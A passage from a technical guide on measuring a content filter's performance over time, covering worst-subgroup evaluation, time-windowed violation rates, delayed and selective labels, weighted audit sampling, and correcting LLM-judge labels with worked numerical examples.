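The third remedy is to find the worst group with one set of labels and measure it with another. If reviewers use half of each group's 100 labels to choose the lowest scorer, its accuracy on the other half averages the correct 90%, but the standard error rises from 3 points to 4.2. When the groups really differ, this method has a smaller error in the opposite direction. Reviewers may pick a group that isn't the worst, so the result overstates the worst group's accuracy on average. With a stream, reviewers don't need to split the labels because next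 week's can serve as the second set, but only if the classifier's performance hasn't changed.

### Groups nobody named

A classifier can also fail a group that isn't on anyone's list. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) addresses this by considering every possible subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share α of the data. The evaluator chooses α and the attributes that may define a subgroup, such as age and race. The worst-case loss is the highest average loss in any of these subgroups. To calculate it, the evaluator works out the expected loss for each combination of attributes, ranks the data from highest to lowest expected loss, and averages the expected loss over the top share α.

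For the filter, with language as the only attribute and α set to 5%, the worst subgroup consists of all of language D, which is 2% of the traffic, and enough of C to make up the other 3%. Its violation rate is

(2 × 3.00% + 3 × 0.75%) / 5 = 1.65%.

One can also fix the limit and find the smallest share of traffic at which the worst case meets it. Here that share is 14%, and the worst mix of that size consists of D, C and a little of B. Any mix of languages that accounts for at least 14% of the traffic therefore has a violation rate of 1% or less.

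The method needs attributes that predict errors. Suppose an evaluator has only a list of right and wrong decisions, coded 0 and 1, for 1,000 inputs with 20 errors. A subgroup with a 5% share has at least 50 members, and nothing in the data rules out one that contains all 20 errors and 30 correct decisions. The bound is therefore

highest possible error rate = overall error rate / minimum share = 2% / 5% = 40%.

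This bound is valid but crude, because it depends only on the overall error rate. Two classifiers with the same overall rate get the same bound, even if one spreads its errors evenly across dialects and the other concentrates them on one.

Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, then estimate the worst case on data this model has not seen, correcting for its errors. They tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They set α to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. In the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average.

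They also applied it to four models for the satellite images in *WILDS*, all with an accuracy of about 60% on the older images. The model with the lowest average loss on those images scored 51% on images from 2016 to 2018, and 31% on the African ones. The model with the best worst-case result scored 56% overall and 38% in Africa. This is encouraging because the method used only the older images, but the test was fairly easy. It compared only four models, and earlier work had already found that the second model's type performed well under shifts.

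### How SHIFT looks for subgroups in decline

A high worst-case loss doesn't show whether the classifier's performance on a subgroup has got worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with SHIFT, a framework that compares labelled data from two settings, such as two hospitals or two periods. The user sets in advance the smallest subgroup size worth finding and the largest tolerable drop in performance.

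SHIFT splits the change in a subgroup's loss into two parts. One comes from covariate shift and the other from concept drift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift. For each part, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that no subgroup above the minimum size has lost more than the tolerance. The test for an outcome shift works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data from both settings into a training part and a test part.
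2. On the training part, fit models that predict the classifier's loss from the input's features, separately for the old and the new setting.
3. Mark every input for which the predicted loss has risen by more than the tolerance. These inputs form the candidate subgroup.
4. On the test part, check whether the average rise in that subgroup really exceeds the tolerance, after correcting for errors in the fitted models.

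If a test finds such a subgroup, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. It keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so with little data it may keep variables that have nothing to do with the decline.

In one simulation, only about 8% of the inputs shifted and overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point. SHIFT outperformed two general tests of whether distributions differ, but with 2,000 data points it detected this outcome shift in only 56% of runs. The other two tests detected it in 26% and 6%. For a covariate shift in a subgroup, SHIFT succeeded in 94% of runs and the other tests in 0% and 46%.

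The most convincing real example is a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. Singh and colleagues compared 7,468 records from an academic hospital with 6,515 from a hospital that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy was 6.1 points lower at the second hospital, but 15.4 points lower in a subgroup containing 42% of its patients. SHIFT's leading explanation was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, the test for a covariate shift no longer detected a significant decline in any subgroup.

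In another example, they took a model trained on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, and applied it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half the people. Updating the model only for that subgroup raised the model's overall AUROC from 69.2% to 74.8%, compared with 73.0% from retraining it for everyone. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

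A test on the *WILDS* comments may be more relevant to the filter's operator. A toxicity classifier was only 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mention women than on the rest, but SHIFT found evidence of a subgroup, making up at least 5% of the comments, in which the gap was more than 5 points. Comments in this subgroup tended to be about politics, race and identity.

### Declared or discovered groups

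Declared groups should form the core of a regular report. They stay the same from week to week, so readers can follow a trend. The operator also knows in advance which groups are small and can sample them more heavily. People who write in language D can look up how well the filter works for them.

A search could easily miss language D because its share is only 2%. Singh and colleagues recommend a minimum of 100 data points per subgroup, which is 5% of the filter's 2,000 weekly labels. Even with a lower minimum, SHIFT would miss D if its violation rate had been 3% all along, because SHIFT looks only for declines in performance.

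Searching for groups is useful because failures don't always follow familiar categories. Few people would have thought to list "patients with many emergency visits" as a group before the readmission model failed them. But groups found by searching are less certain. In Singh and colleagues' simulations of small subgroups, SHIFT identified the members of the true subgroup with an accuracy of 74% in one case and 42% in another. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* lists how to tell when a subgroup is reproducible as one of the field's recurring problems.

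Newer methods waste less data on the search. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) starts with the whole population and repeatedly shrinks it towards a subgroup whose average exceeds a chosen cutoff, which for the filter could be the 1% limit. It decides what to remove using only data already outside the current subgroup, so the data inside remain a fair sample for testing it. In simulations and a survey experiment, it found better subgroups than existing methods with comparable guarantees. It assumes that all the data come from one unchanging distribution, so on a stream it is safest over a short period.

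The two approaches work well together if the operator confirms discovered groups before reporting them. The operator could search for subgroups every quarter, with the minimum size and tolerance fixed beforehand, and describe any it finds in words that reviewers can apply to a new message. If labels drawn after the search confirm the problem, the operator adds the subgroup to the declared list under a new version number. The subgroup's published figures should begin with those later labels, since the ones that led to its discovery would make it look worse than it is.

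## Scoring the stream in time order

With the rule for violations and the list of groups in place, the operator can start scoring. Test-then-train scoring takes four steps:

1. When a message arrives, record the message, the time, its group, the version of the filter and the filter's decision.
2. Keep the record in a queue until a label arrives. Most messages never get one.
3. When the label arrives, compare it with the recorded decision and enter the result under the time of the decision.
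4. Only then release the message for training.

The last two steps have to come in this order because a model can memorise what it trains on. The image models described earlier were almost perfect on their training images, even in the groups where they later failed.

The score also has to use the decision the filter made when the message arrived. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) contrasts this with re-evaluation, in which a model that has learned from newer labels predicts again before the message's own label arrives. Re-evaluation can show whether an updated filter would have caught a message, but it shouldn't change the count of violations, because the recipient has already read the message.

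### Three ways to average over time

Let e(i) be 1 if the *i*-th reviewed message is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define three running averages:

cumulative rate = (e(1) + … + e(i)) / i

window rate = (e(i − w + 1) + … + e(i)) / w

fading rate = S(i) / N(i), where S(i) = e(i) + α × S(i − 1) and N(i) = 1 + α × N(i − 1).

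S and N start at zero. The window rate is computed over the last *w* messages, or over all messages so far if there are fewer than *w*. The fading rate counts every message, but each new message multiplies the weights of all earlier ones by α, a number slightly below 1.

The table applies all three to eight reviewed messages, with a window of 4 and α = 0.75.

| Message | Violation? | Cumulative | Window of 4 | S | N | Fading |
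|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 3 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.75 | 2.31 | 32% |
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.56 | 2.73 | 21% |
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 25% | 0.42 | 3.05 | 14% |
| 6 | 0 | 17% | 0% | 0.32 | 3.29 | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 29% | 25% | 1.24 | 3.47 | 36% |
| 8 | 1 | 38% | 50% | 1.93 | 3.60 | 54% |

At message 6 the window rate drops from 25% to zero only because message 2 has left the window. The fading rate doesn't drop suddenly like this. After the two violations at the end, both rates are well above the cumulative rate, which still gives full weight to the stretch without violations.

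N approaches 1/(1 − α), the effective memory of the fading rate, which is 4 messages for α = 0.75 and 1,000 for α = 0.999. With α = 0.999, the fading rate adapts more slowly than a window of 1,000 messages but is less noisy. If the true violation rate suddenly changes, the window contains only newer messages after 1,000 messages, while the older ones still have 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of the weight in the fading rate. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show that for independent results the fading rate has the same variance as a plain average over (1 + α)/(1 − α) messages, or about 2,000 for α = 0.999.

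A window is probably better than a fading rate for published figures, because "the last four weeks" is much easier to explain to readers than a fading factor. A fading rate needs almost no storage, which matters for a small sensor but less for the filter's operator, who already keeps a log.

The cumulative rate is a poor tool for detecting change. Gama and colleagues ran a standard change-detection test on eight combinations of artificial stream and learning algorithm, each with one abrupt change. The test missed the change in seven of the eight when it used the cumulative error. It nearly always found the change when it used windows or fading factors, but longer memory delayed detection. In one combination, raising the fading factor α from 0.997 to 0.9994 increased the average delay from 2,155 examples to 6,103.

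A short window reveals changes quickly but gives an imprecise estimate. At a true violation rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points for 1,000 reviewed messages and 0.2 points for 10,000. These margins are correct only if violations occur independently, which they may not. On a stream of electricity-market records, Prati and de Faria found that a classifier's fading error rate had nine times the variance expected under independence, so a margin of error should have been three times as wide. Some of the excess variance may have come from real changes in the classifier's performance. On a stream of airline delays, they found almost no excess. Because no single window length suits every purpose, Shankar and colleagues recommend tracking several at once. The filter's operator could use one week to catch sudden failures and four weeks for a steadier estimate.

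### Windows for small groups

A shared window of 1,000 randomly drawn reviewed messages contains about 20 from language D. At D's true violation rate of 3%, more than half of these windows would contain no violations in D.

The operator can give each language its own window, defined by time or by number of labels. With 2,000 random reviews a week, the two definitions produce very different windows.

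| Language | Labels in the last 4 weeks | Time needed for 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,600 | 2 days |
| B | 1,600 | 1 week |
| C | 640 | 2.5 weeks |
| D | 160 | 10 weeks |

Windows of fixed time cover the same period in every language, so the rates are comparable, but with 160 labels D's rate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Windows of 400 labels narrow that to 1.7 points but respond more slowly. If D's violation rate rose from 3% to 10% for four weeks, its last 400 labels would average only 5.8%. These windows also make comparisons between languages misleading, because they cover different periods. If the filter had failed in every language last month and then recovered, the failure would still raise D's rate but not A's.

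Windows of fixed time are safer for comparing languages. For language D, the operator can also report a second figure based on the last 400 labels from D. A fading rate can serve the same purpose if the operator updates it only when a label from D arrives, so that its memory is 1/(1 − α) labels from D. Prati and de Faria use this approach for rare classes.

The miss rate needs even longer windows, because a window may contain no harmful messages from a small language at all. If they make up a share *p* of reviewed messages, the chance of this in a window of *w* messages is, as for a clean sample,

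(1 − *p*)ʷ.

Harmful messages in language C make up 0.12% of all traffic, so 30% of windows of 1,000 messages would contain none. In those windows, the miss rate is zero divided by zero. Some software silently reports this as 0% or 100%, but the correct entry is "no data". The formula underestimates the share of empty windows if rare events come in bursts. In a stream of credit card transactions, it predicts that 17.7% of windows of 1,000 would contain no fraud, but Prati and de Faria found that 38.1% did.

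Pooling several weeks can distort a miss rate even when there are plenty of labels. Suppose the filter misses 25% of 20,000 harmful messages in one week and 50% of 5,000 the next. The two-week miss rate is 7,500/25,000, or 30%, which is well below the current rate of 50% because the first week contributes four times as many harmful messages.

### Labels that arrive late

Shankar and colleagues illustrated the effect of late labels with their New York taxi data. They labelled only 10% of the predictions, delayed each label randomly and plotted accuracy again. The new curve differed from the true one, partly because the simulation dated each result by its label's arrival, which put results from several earlier periods in the same window. An operator can avoid that part of the distortion by recording each result under the date of the decision.

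When review takes time, the most recent weeks are incomplete, and their first results may be biased. For example, reviewers who draw 2,000 messages from one week might settle the clear cases within days but need longer for the messages they disagree on. If a larger share of those messages turn out to be violations, the first results will understate the violation rate.

| Time after the end of the week | Messages with labels | Violations | Rate so far | Possible final rate |
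|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,900 | 5 | 0.26% | 0.25–5.25% |
| 2 weeks | 1,980 | 8 | 0.40% | 0.40–1.40% |
| 4 weeks | 2,000 | 10 | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The last column covers every case from none of the remaining messages being violations to all of them, but it doesn't include sampling error. If the operator published the rates so far without comment, the latest weeks would always look best. The operator should mark recent rates as incomplete, announce when each week's figure becomes final, and keep the earlier figures visible next to the revised ones. The window also has to be longer than the usual labeling delay, because a one-week window never contains any labels if they take a month.

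Prati and de Faria propose filling the gap with the classifier's own probabilities. Applied to the filter, their method gives

provisional rate = (confirmed violations + sum of the probabilities that pending messages are violations) / all messages in the sample.

If the 100 messages still pending after three days have an average violation probability of 6%, the provisional rate is (5 + 6)/2,000 = 0.55%. When a label arrives, the operator replaces that message's probability in the count with 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise. The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 6% of the messages given a probability of 6% are violations.

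The evidence for this method is mixed. In one credit card fraud experiment, every transaction that the model approved got a label, but only 10% of those it flagged did. Over 15 runs, an evaluation based only on labelled transactions understated the share of frauds caught by 43 percentage points. Using calibrated probabilities reduced the error to 1 point, but the error was 14 points when labels were also late. On network intrusion data, the method almost eliminated the error in the share of attacks caught, but it understated by 7 points the share of normal traffic correctly passed, while ignoring the missing labels overstated that share by only 4 points.

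Uncalibrated probabilities can produce badly wrong estimates. In a single run on the fraud data, they gave an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, of 0.95 when the true value was 0.01. The missing labels all belonged to transactions the model had flagged, so it had already scored them as likely frauds. An operator who uses probabilities at all should calibrate them on labelled messages and present the result as an estimate until the labels arrive.

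### When the model changes

A window that spans an update mixes two classifiers. Suppose the old version has a violation rate of 0.5% and the new one 1.5%. A week after the update, the four-week rate is 0.75%, which is under the limit even though the current version is well over it. The operator should start a new window for each version and count late labels towards the version that made the decision. The combined rate is still worth publishing because it measures what users experienced.

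Before switching to a new version, the operator can run it alongside the old one without acting on its output and score both on the same reviewed messages, which makes the comparison much more precise. A classifier that learns continuously has no clear versions, but the operator can save a numbered copy every day and log which copy was in use.

Some changes come without notice, especially when another company supplies the model. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes this problem in the Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. Its maintainers say they can't announce every model update and scores may change without warning. The paper recommends that anyone running a long-term benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model. If the results for the control set have changed, all the earlier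 models need rescoring too.

The filter's operator can use the same idea by keeping a fixed reference set, for example 250 harmful and 250 harmless messages in each language, that is never used to train the filter. The operator runs the filter on this set every week and after every update. If the filter is deterministic, even one changed decision shows that the filter has changed. If the live violation rate rises while the reference results stay the same, the cause is more likely to be a change in the traffic or in how reviewers label messages. To tell these two apart, the operator can mix some reference messages into the reviewers' normal work and check whether the reviewers still give them the same labels.

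A fixed set can't replace scoring on live traffic. Haug et al. point out that testing on a separate labelled set gives only snapshots, which can miss short-lived changes, and that the set has to be updated as the stream changes. A filter could keep a perfect score on last year's messages while missing all the slang that has appeared since. The operator should add a new reference set from time to time and run the old and new sets together for a while, so that the series has no unexplained break.

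### Systems that adjust themselves

Some systems change their threshold after every violation to keep the violation rate near a target. Their long-run violation rate is a poor measure of how good they are, because the adjustment alone guarantees that the rate stays near the target. Opoku and Banahene (2026) show this in *PromptShift-CRC* for a system that monitors the output of a language model.

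For each prompt, the system sets a ceiling before it knows how risky the model's response will be. The response then gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and a score above the ceiling counts as a violation. A ceiling above 0.5 is a sign that the response could be risky, so the system intervenes, for instance by asking for human review. With a target rate *r*, the system keeps a running level a(t), which starts at *r* and changes after every prompt:

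a(t + 1) = a(t) + γ × (r − v(t)).

Here v(t) is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. The ceiling is a quantile of past risk scores, at the level (1 − a(t)) × (1 + m(t)), where m(t) is the largest weight the system gives to any single past score. A lower a(t) therefore means a higher ceiling and fewer violations. With *r* = 10% and γ = 0.02, each violation lowers a(t) by 0.018 and each prompt without one raises it by 0.002. Nine prompts without a violation therefore cancel out one violation, which matches the target of one in ten.

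The level can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the ceiling becomes infinite and no violation is possible, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, every response is a violation and the level falls. Adding up the changes over *T* prompts gives

|violation rate − r| ≤ (max(r, 1 − r) + γ) / (T × γ).

After 2,300 prompts, with the same *r* and γ, the right-hand side is 0.02, so the violation rate must lie between 8% and 12%. This bound holds for any sequence of scores and any weights, even useless ones. Opoku and Banahene credit it to earlier work by Gibbs and Candès.

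Over a short stretch the guarantee is very weak. In a window of *K* prompts,

violation rate − r = (level at the start − level after the end) / (K × γ).

The level can fall by at most 1 + 2γ, so this rules out only violation rates above 53% in a window of 120 prompts. Opoku and Banahene therefore compare systems on two local measures: the violation rate just after a known shift, usually over the first 150 prompts, and the highest violation rate in any window, usually of 120 prompts.

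Opoku and Banahene built PromptShift-CRC to do well on these measures. It gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, and relies on recent prompts when nothing similar is available. They tested it on five kinds of artificial stream, with 30 random versions of each, and on real model outputs. In one of the tests on real outputs, the language model GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. They divided the prompts into four blocks by the toxicity of the prompts, and ran the blocks in all 24 possible orders.

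The table compares PromptShift-CRC with four other methods. Adaptive CRC makes the same adjustment after each prompt but weights all prompts in a recent window equally. DtACI combines several step sizes. The other two methods do not adjust after violations. The target is 10%.

| Method | Artificial: overall | After a shift | Worst window | Toxicity: overall | After a shift | Worst window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
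| Fixed ceiling | 66.6% | 80.2% | 98.6% | 13.3% | 14.4% | 39.0% |
| Rolling window | 14.6% | 31.1% | 52.4% | 9.9% | 11.4% | 29.7% |
| Adaptive CRC | 9.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.7% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 20.4% |
| DtACI | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 21.7% |

On the toxicity streams, the rolling window's overall rate is very close to the target, but almost 30% of the responses in its worst window were violations. The three self-adjusting methods have nearly the same overall rates, and their local rates differ only modestly.

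A method can also lower its violation rate by setting higher ceilings, which leads to more interventions. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods at the same average ceiling, PromptShift-CRC's violation rate after a shift was within 0.55 percentage points of Adaptive CRC's, and DtACI did as well or better in most settings. The similarity weights therefore added very little. PromptShift-CRC's main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a window length. Of the five lengths tested for Adaptive CRC, the shortest worked best on the artificial streams and the longest on the toxicity streams. PromptShift-CRC always did better than Adaptive CRC with the worst length.

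Another test shows that hitting the target can mean little. On multiple-choice exam questions, all the self-adjusting methods came close to 10% violations, but they set the ceiling so high that they flagged at least 99.9% of the questions for intervention. For a filter, the false block rate would reveal this problem, so it has to appear alongside the violation rate.

Noise exaggerates the figure for the worst window, as it does for the worst group, so the figure needs a baseline. On the exam questions, PromptShift-CRC's worst window averaged 14.6% when the questions came in four blocks, one for each broad subject area, and 14.5% when they came in random order. Nearly all the excess over 10% was therefore noise. An operator can make the same check by shuffling the scored messages and recalculating the worst window.

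On live traffic, the operator can calculate the rate after a shift only if they know when the shift happened, for example after a model update or a launch in a new country. They can calculate the worst window without that date, and can do so for each language. Checking each language is worthwhile because the guarantee covers only the stream as a whole. If the filter adjusted itself to hold its overall violation rate at exactly 0.5%, the rate in language D could still be as high as 25%.

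## Getting true labels from live traffic

All of these scores depend on trusted labels, but the labels that are easiest to get are rarely a fair sample of the traffic. The filter's operator gets some labels without asking, because senders appeal against blocks and recipients report harmful messages. However, appeals reveal only wrong blocks, reports reveal only some of the misses, and both depend on who takes the trouble to complain.

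Suppose 10% of wrongly blocked senders appeal in language A but only 1% do in language B, perhaps because the appeal form is available only in A. In an ordinary week, the operator would receive about 140 justified appeals in A and 80 in B, although the filter wrongly blocks nearly six times as many messages in B.

Reports have similar gaps. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing service Pinterest measures harmful content. They point out that many harms go unreported, that some people don't report content they were looking for, and that rare kinds of violation produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, the share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Reports can still give early warning of a problem, but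 they can't be used to measure the violation rate.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A classifier's own decisions often determine which outcomes become known, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a tumour classifier flags 60 of 1,000 patients, and only those 60 get a biopsy. The biopsies find 40 tumours. If the classifier missed another 10, its miss rate is 20%, but the hospital's records show no misses.

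*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist. A blocked message is harmful or harmless whether or not anyone reads it, so a reviewer can still label it. But a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. In such cases, accuracy measured on the observed outcomes can be too high where it matters most. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of people denied bail who would not have reoffended. It therefore considers every possible distribution of the missing labels instead of assuming one.

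Expert opinion can partly make up for missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone observes their recovery. It applies the usual metrics to patients with a known outcome and evaluates the others separately against experts' guesses about what would have happened. Separating the two groups is sensible because a guess is weaker evidence than an observed outcome.

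### Models that change the outcome

A medical model can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital, and 40 of them would return without further care. In response, doctors give all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents half of the readmissions. Because the appointments worked, only 20 patients return, and the share of correct warnings appears to be 20% instead of 40%.

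Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, studied a model that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days. If doctors tend to treat patients with a high predicted risk, the observed share of correct high-risk predictions is too low and the share of correct low-risk predictions is too high. The overestimate is more dangerous because it can hide a real decline in the model's performance and delay the alarm.

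One remedy is for the hospital to assign treatments at random with known probabilities, which can still favour the treatment the model recommends. The hospital then weights each outcome by one over the probability of the treatment the patient received, so a patient whose treatment had a 20% chance counts five times. If randomising is unacceptable, the hospital can estimate the probabilities from doctors' past choices. This works only if every kind of patient sometimes gets each treatment, and if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The first condition is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors have more reason to follow its recommendation every time.

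Feng and colleagues compared monitors in 12 simulated scenarios in which patients' risks suddenly rose. A monitor that ignored the doctors' response detected the rise fastest when it affected everyone, but only because the monitor's figures had already dropped when the model went into use. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Randomising helped only when the change concerned the treatment that doctors chose less often.

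The most powerful of the adjusted monitors checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup, given the treatment each patient received. It doesn't need estimated probabilities or randomisation, but without randomisation it assumes that the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices. Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable option for this model. A hospital should run its own simulations before adopting it, because the results depend on how closely doctors follow the model.

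### Auditing allowed and blocked messages

The filter's operator has an easier task, because blocking a message doesn't change whether it broke the policy. A random audit can therefore recover the missing labels, as long as it includes blocked messages. Both the miss rate and the false block rate depend on them.

In an ordinary week the filter blocks 24,800 of the million messages, so a random sample of 2,000 contains only about 50 blocked ones. If the operator instead draws 1,600 allowed and 400 blocked messages, the margin of error for the false block rate shrinks from 0.44 to 0.12 percentage points. The margin for the violation rate grows only from 0.31 to 0.34 points. The margin for the miss rate barely shrinks, because most of its uncertainty comes from having only about eight misses in the sample.

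The operator must also divide the reviews between languages. The table compares a proportional split with an equal one and gives the 95% upper bound on the violation rate if reviewers find no violations.

| Language | Proportional: reviews | Bound | Equal: reviews | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 0.2% | 500 | 0.6% |
| B | 400 | 0.7% | 500 | 0.6% |
| C | 160 | 1.9% | 500 | 0.6% |
| D | 40 | 7.2% | 500 | 0.6% |

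With the proportional split, even a clean sample can't show that C or D meets the 1% limit. The equal split can, but it makes the overall rate less precise. The variance of the overall estimate is

sum over languages of (share of traffic)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / reviews,

where *p* is the language's violation rate. If all languages have the same rate, the equal split has about 2.1 times the variance of the proportional one. With the filter's actual rates the ratio is 1.8, and the margin for the overall rate grows from 0.31 to 0.41 points. That seems a fair price, since the overall rate is well under the limit and D's is not. A compromise of 800 reviews in A and 400 in each other language has about 1.5 times the variance if the rates are equal, and still gives D a bound of 0.75%.

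### Reweighting the sample

An equal split over-represents the small languages, so the operator has to undo this when calculating the overall rate:

estimated violation rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *v*(i)/π(i) over the reviewed messages.

*N* is the number of messages screened, *v*(i) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and π(i) is the chance that message *i* had of entering the sample. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In language D, 500 of 20,000 messages enter the sample, so each reviewed message stands for 40. An invented week might look like this:

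| Language | Violations in 500 reviews | Each stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| B | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| C | 4 | 160 | 640 |
| D | 15 | 40 | 600 |
| **All** | **24** | | **5,240** |

The reweighted rate is 0.52%. The raw share, 24 out of 2,000, is 1.2%, which would wrongly suggest that the filter as a whole is over its limit. The estimator is unbiased because a message with a 1 in 40 chance of being sampled counts 40 times when it is sampled, so on average it counts once. The operator must know this chance for every reviewed message, and every message must have a chance above zero. Appeals and reports can't meet these conditions.

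The same formula works when the operator splits the sample by both language and decision. With 400 allowed and 100 blocked messages from each language, the margin for B's false block rate is about 0.5 points, compared with 1.9 points under proportional sampling.

An operator can also give riskier messages a higher chance of being sampled, as YouTube does with its strata. At Pinterest, an item's chance is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which ensures that low-scoring items can still be sampled. Over a year of daily use, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. A poor score mainly makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate.

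Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In the same simulation, sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items that were unlikely to be picked had very large weights. A violation in the filter's sample that had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being picked would count as 5,000 violations, as many as the filter normally lets through in a week. The worst misses may well be messages that the filter scores as safe, so the operator should give those messages a reasonably high chance of being picked.

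### When to buy labels

The need for labels varies over time. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDemon*, propose a policy that decides when to buy them. It combines two simpler policies, one that buys a batch on a fixed schedule and one that buys a batch only when an anomaly detector notices a change in the inputs. MLDemon works in a cycle:

1. Buy a batch of labels and estimate the model's accuracy.
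2. Use the changes in accuracy between past batches to fit a line that predicts such changes from the anomaly signal.
3. Wait for the scheduled interval.
4. Keep waiting if the recent labels and the signal together make it likely enough that accuracy has stayed within a set tolerance. Otherwise, start again.

If the user only needs to know whether accuracy is above a threshold, MLDemon waits longer before getting more labels when its last estimate was far from the threshold. If the signal has been a poor predictor of accuracy, MLDemon falls back on the fixed schedule.

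Ginart and colleagues define a policy's loss as the price of its labels plus the average error of its estimates. They assume the data can change by at most a small amount Δ with each input. Under this assumption, the worst-case loss of both MLDemon and the fixed schedule grows roughly as Δ^(1/4), and no policy can do substantially better. The detector-only policy has no useful guarantee however small Δ is, because accuracy can fall without triggering the detector.

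In experiments on spam emails, Australian weather records and photographs of faces, MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than the fixed schedule for equally good estimates. In the face photographs, masks became more common over time. The detector-only policy missed the slow early decline in accuracy and requested labels only near the end. On the weather records, the signal was too weak to help, so MLDemon behaved like the fixed schedule.

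These results don't transfer directly to the filter. MLDemon assumes that experts answer instantly and are always right. Its labels also came in batches of 35, and at a violation rate of 0.5%, about 84% of such batches would contain no violations. The operator would probably be safer keeping the weekly audit fixed and using an anomaly signal only to trigger extra reviews. Those reviews over-represent the suspicious hours, so they need reweighting too.

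*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates accuracy without labels during gradual shifts and uses the uncertainty of that estimate to guide which examples to label.

### Correcting a model judge

A large language model can label messages much more cheaply than people can. At Pinterest, using one cut the cost of labelling by a factor of more than 10 and the time by a factor of about 15. But quality varies between models. On one policy, the share of violations that models caught ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above.

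As with YouTube's human reviewers, false positives matter most when violations are rare:

judge's rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Recall is the share of true violations that the judge catches. If 0.5% of messages are violations, and the judge has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, the measured violation rate is about 1.4%. Nearly 70% of the flagged messages are not violations.

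If people have labelled enough messages to estimate the judge's error rates, the operator can solve this equation for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (judge's rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

The formula is sensitive to small errors in its inputs. In the example, it recovers the correct rate of 0.5%, but it would give 1.06% if the operator believed the false positive rate was 0.5% instead of 1%. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their human checks to include many non-violations, and draw the items to check by the same random design as the main sample.

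Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate more directly. The judge labels a large random set of messages, people label a small one, and the judge labels the small one too:

estimate = η × judge's rate on the large set + human rate on the small set − η × judge's rate on the small set.

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the judge flags 1.40% of 100,000 messages. In an audit of 2,000 other messages, people find 10 violations (0.50%) and the judge flags 29 (1.45%). The estimate is 1.40% + 0.50% − 1.45% = 0.45%.

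This estimate is unbiased because both sets come from the same traffic. The judge's rate has the same expected value in each set, so the two terms with η cancel on average and leave the human rate. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that with random sampling, a bad judge can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. In simulations with several kinds of judge error, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests with this correction kept their false positive rate near the intended 5%. The terms no longer cancel on average if people label only the messages that look suspicious.

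The gain in precision depends on the judge and on η. The best value is

η = covariance of human and judge labels / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge labels),

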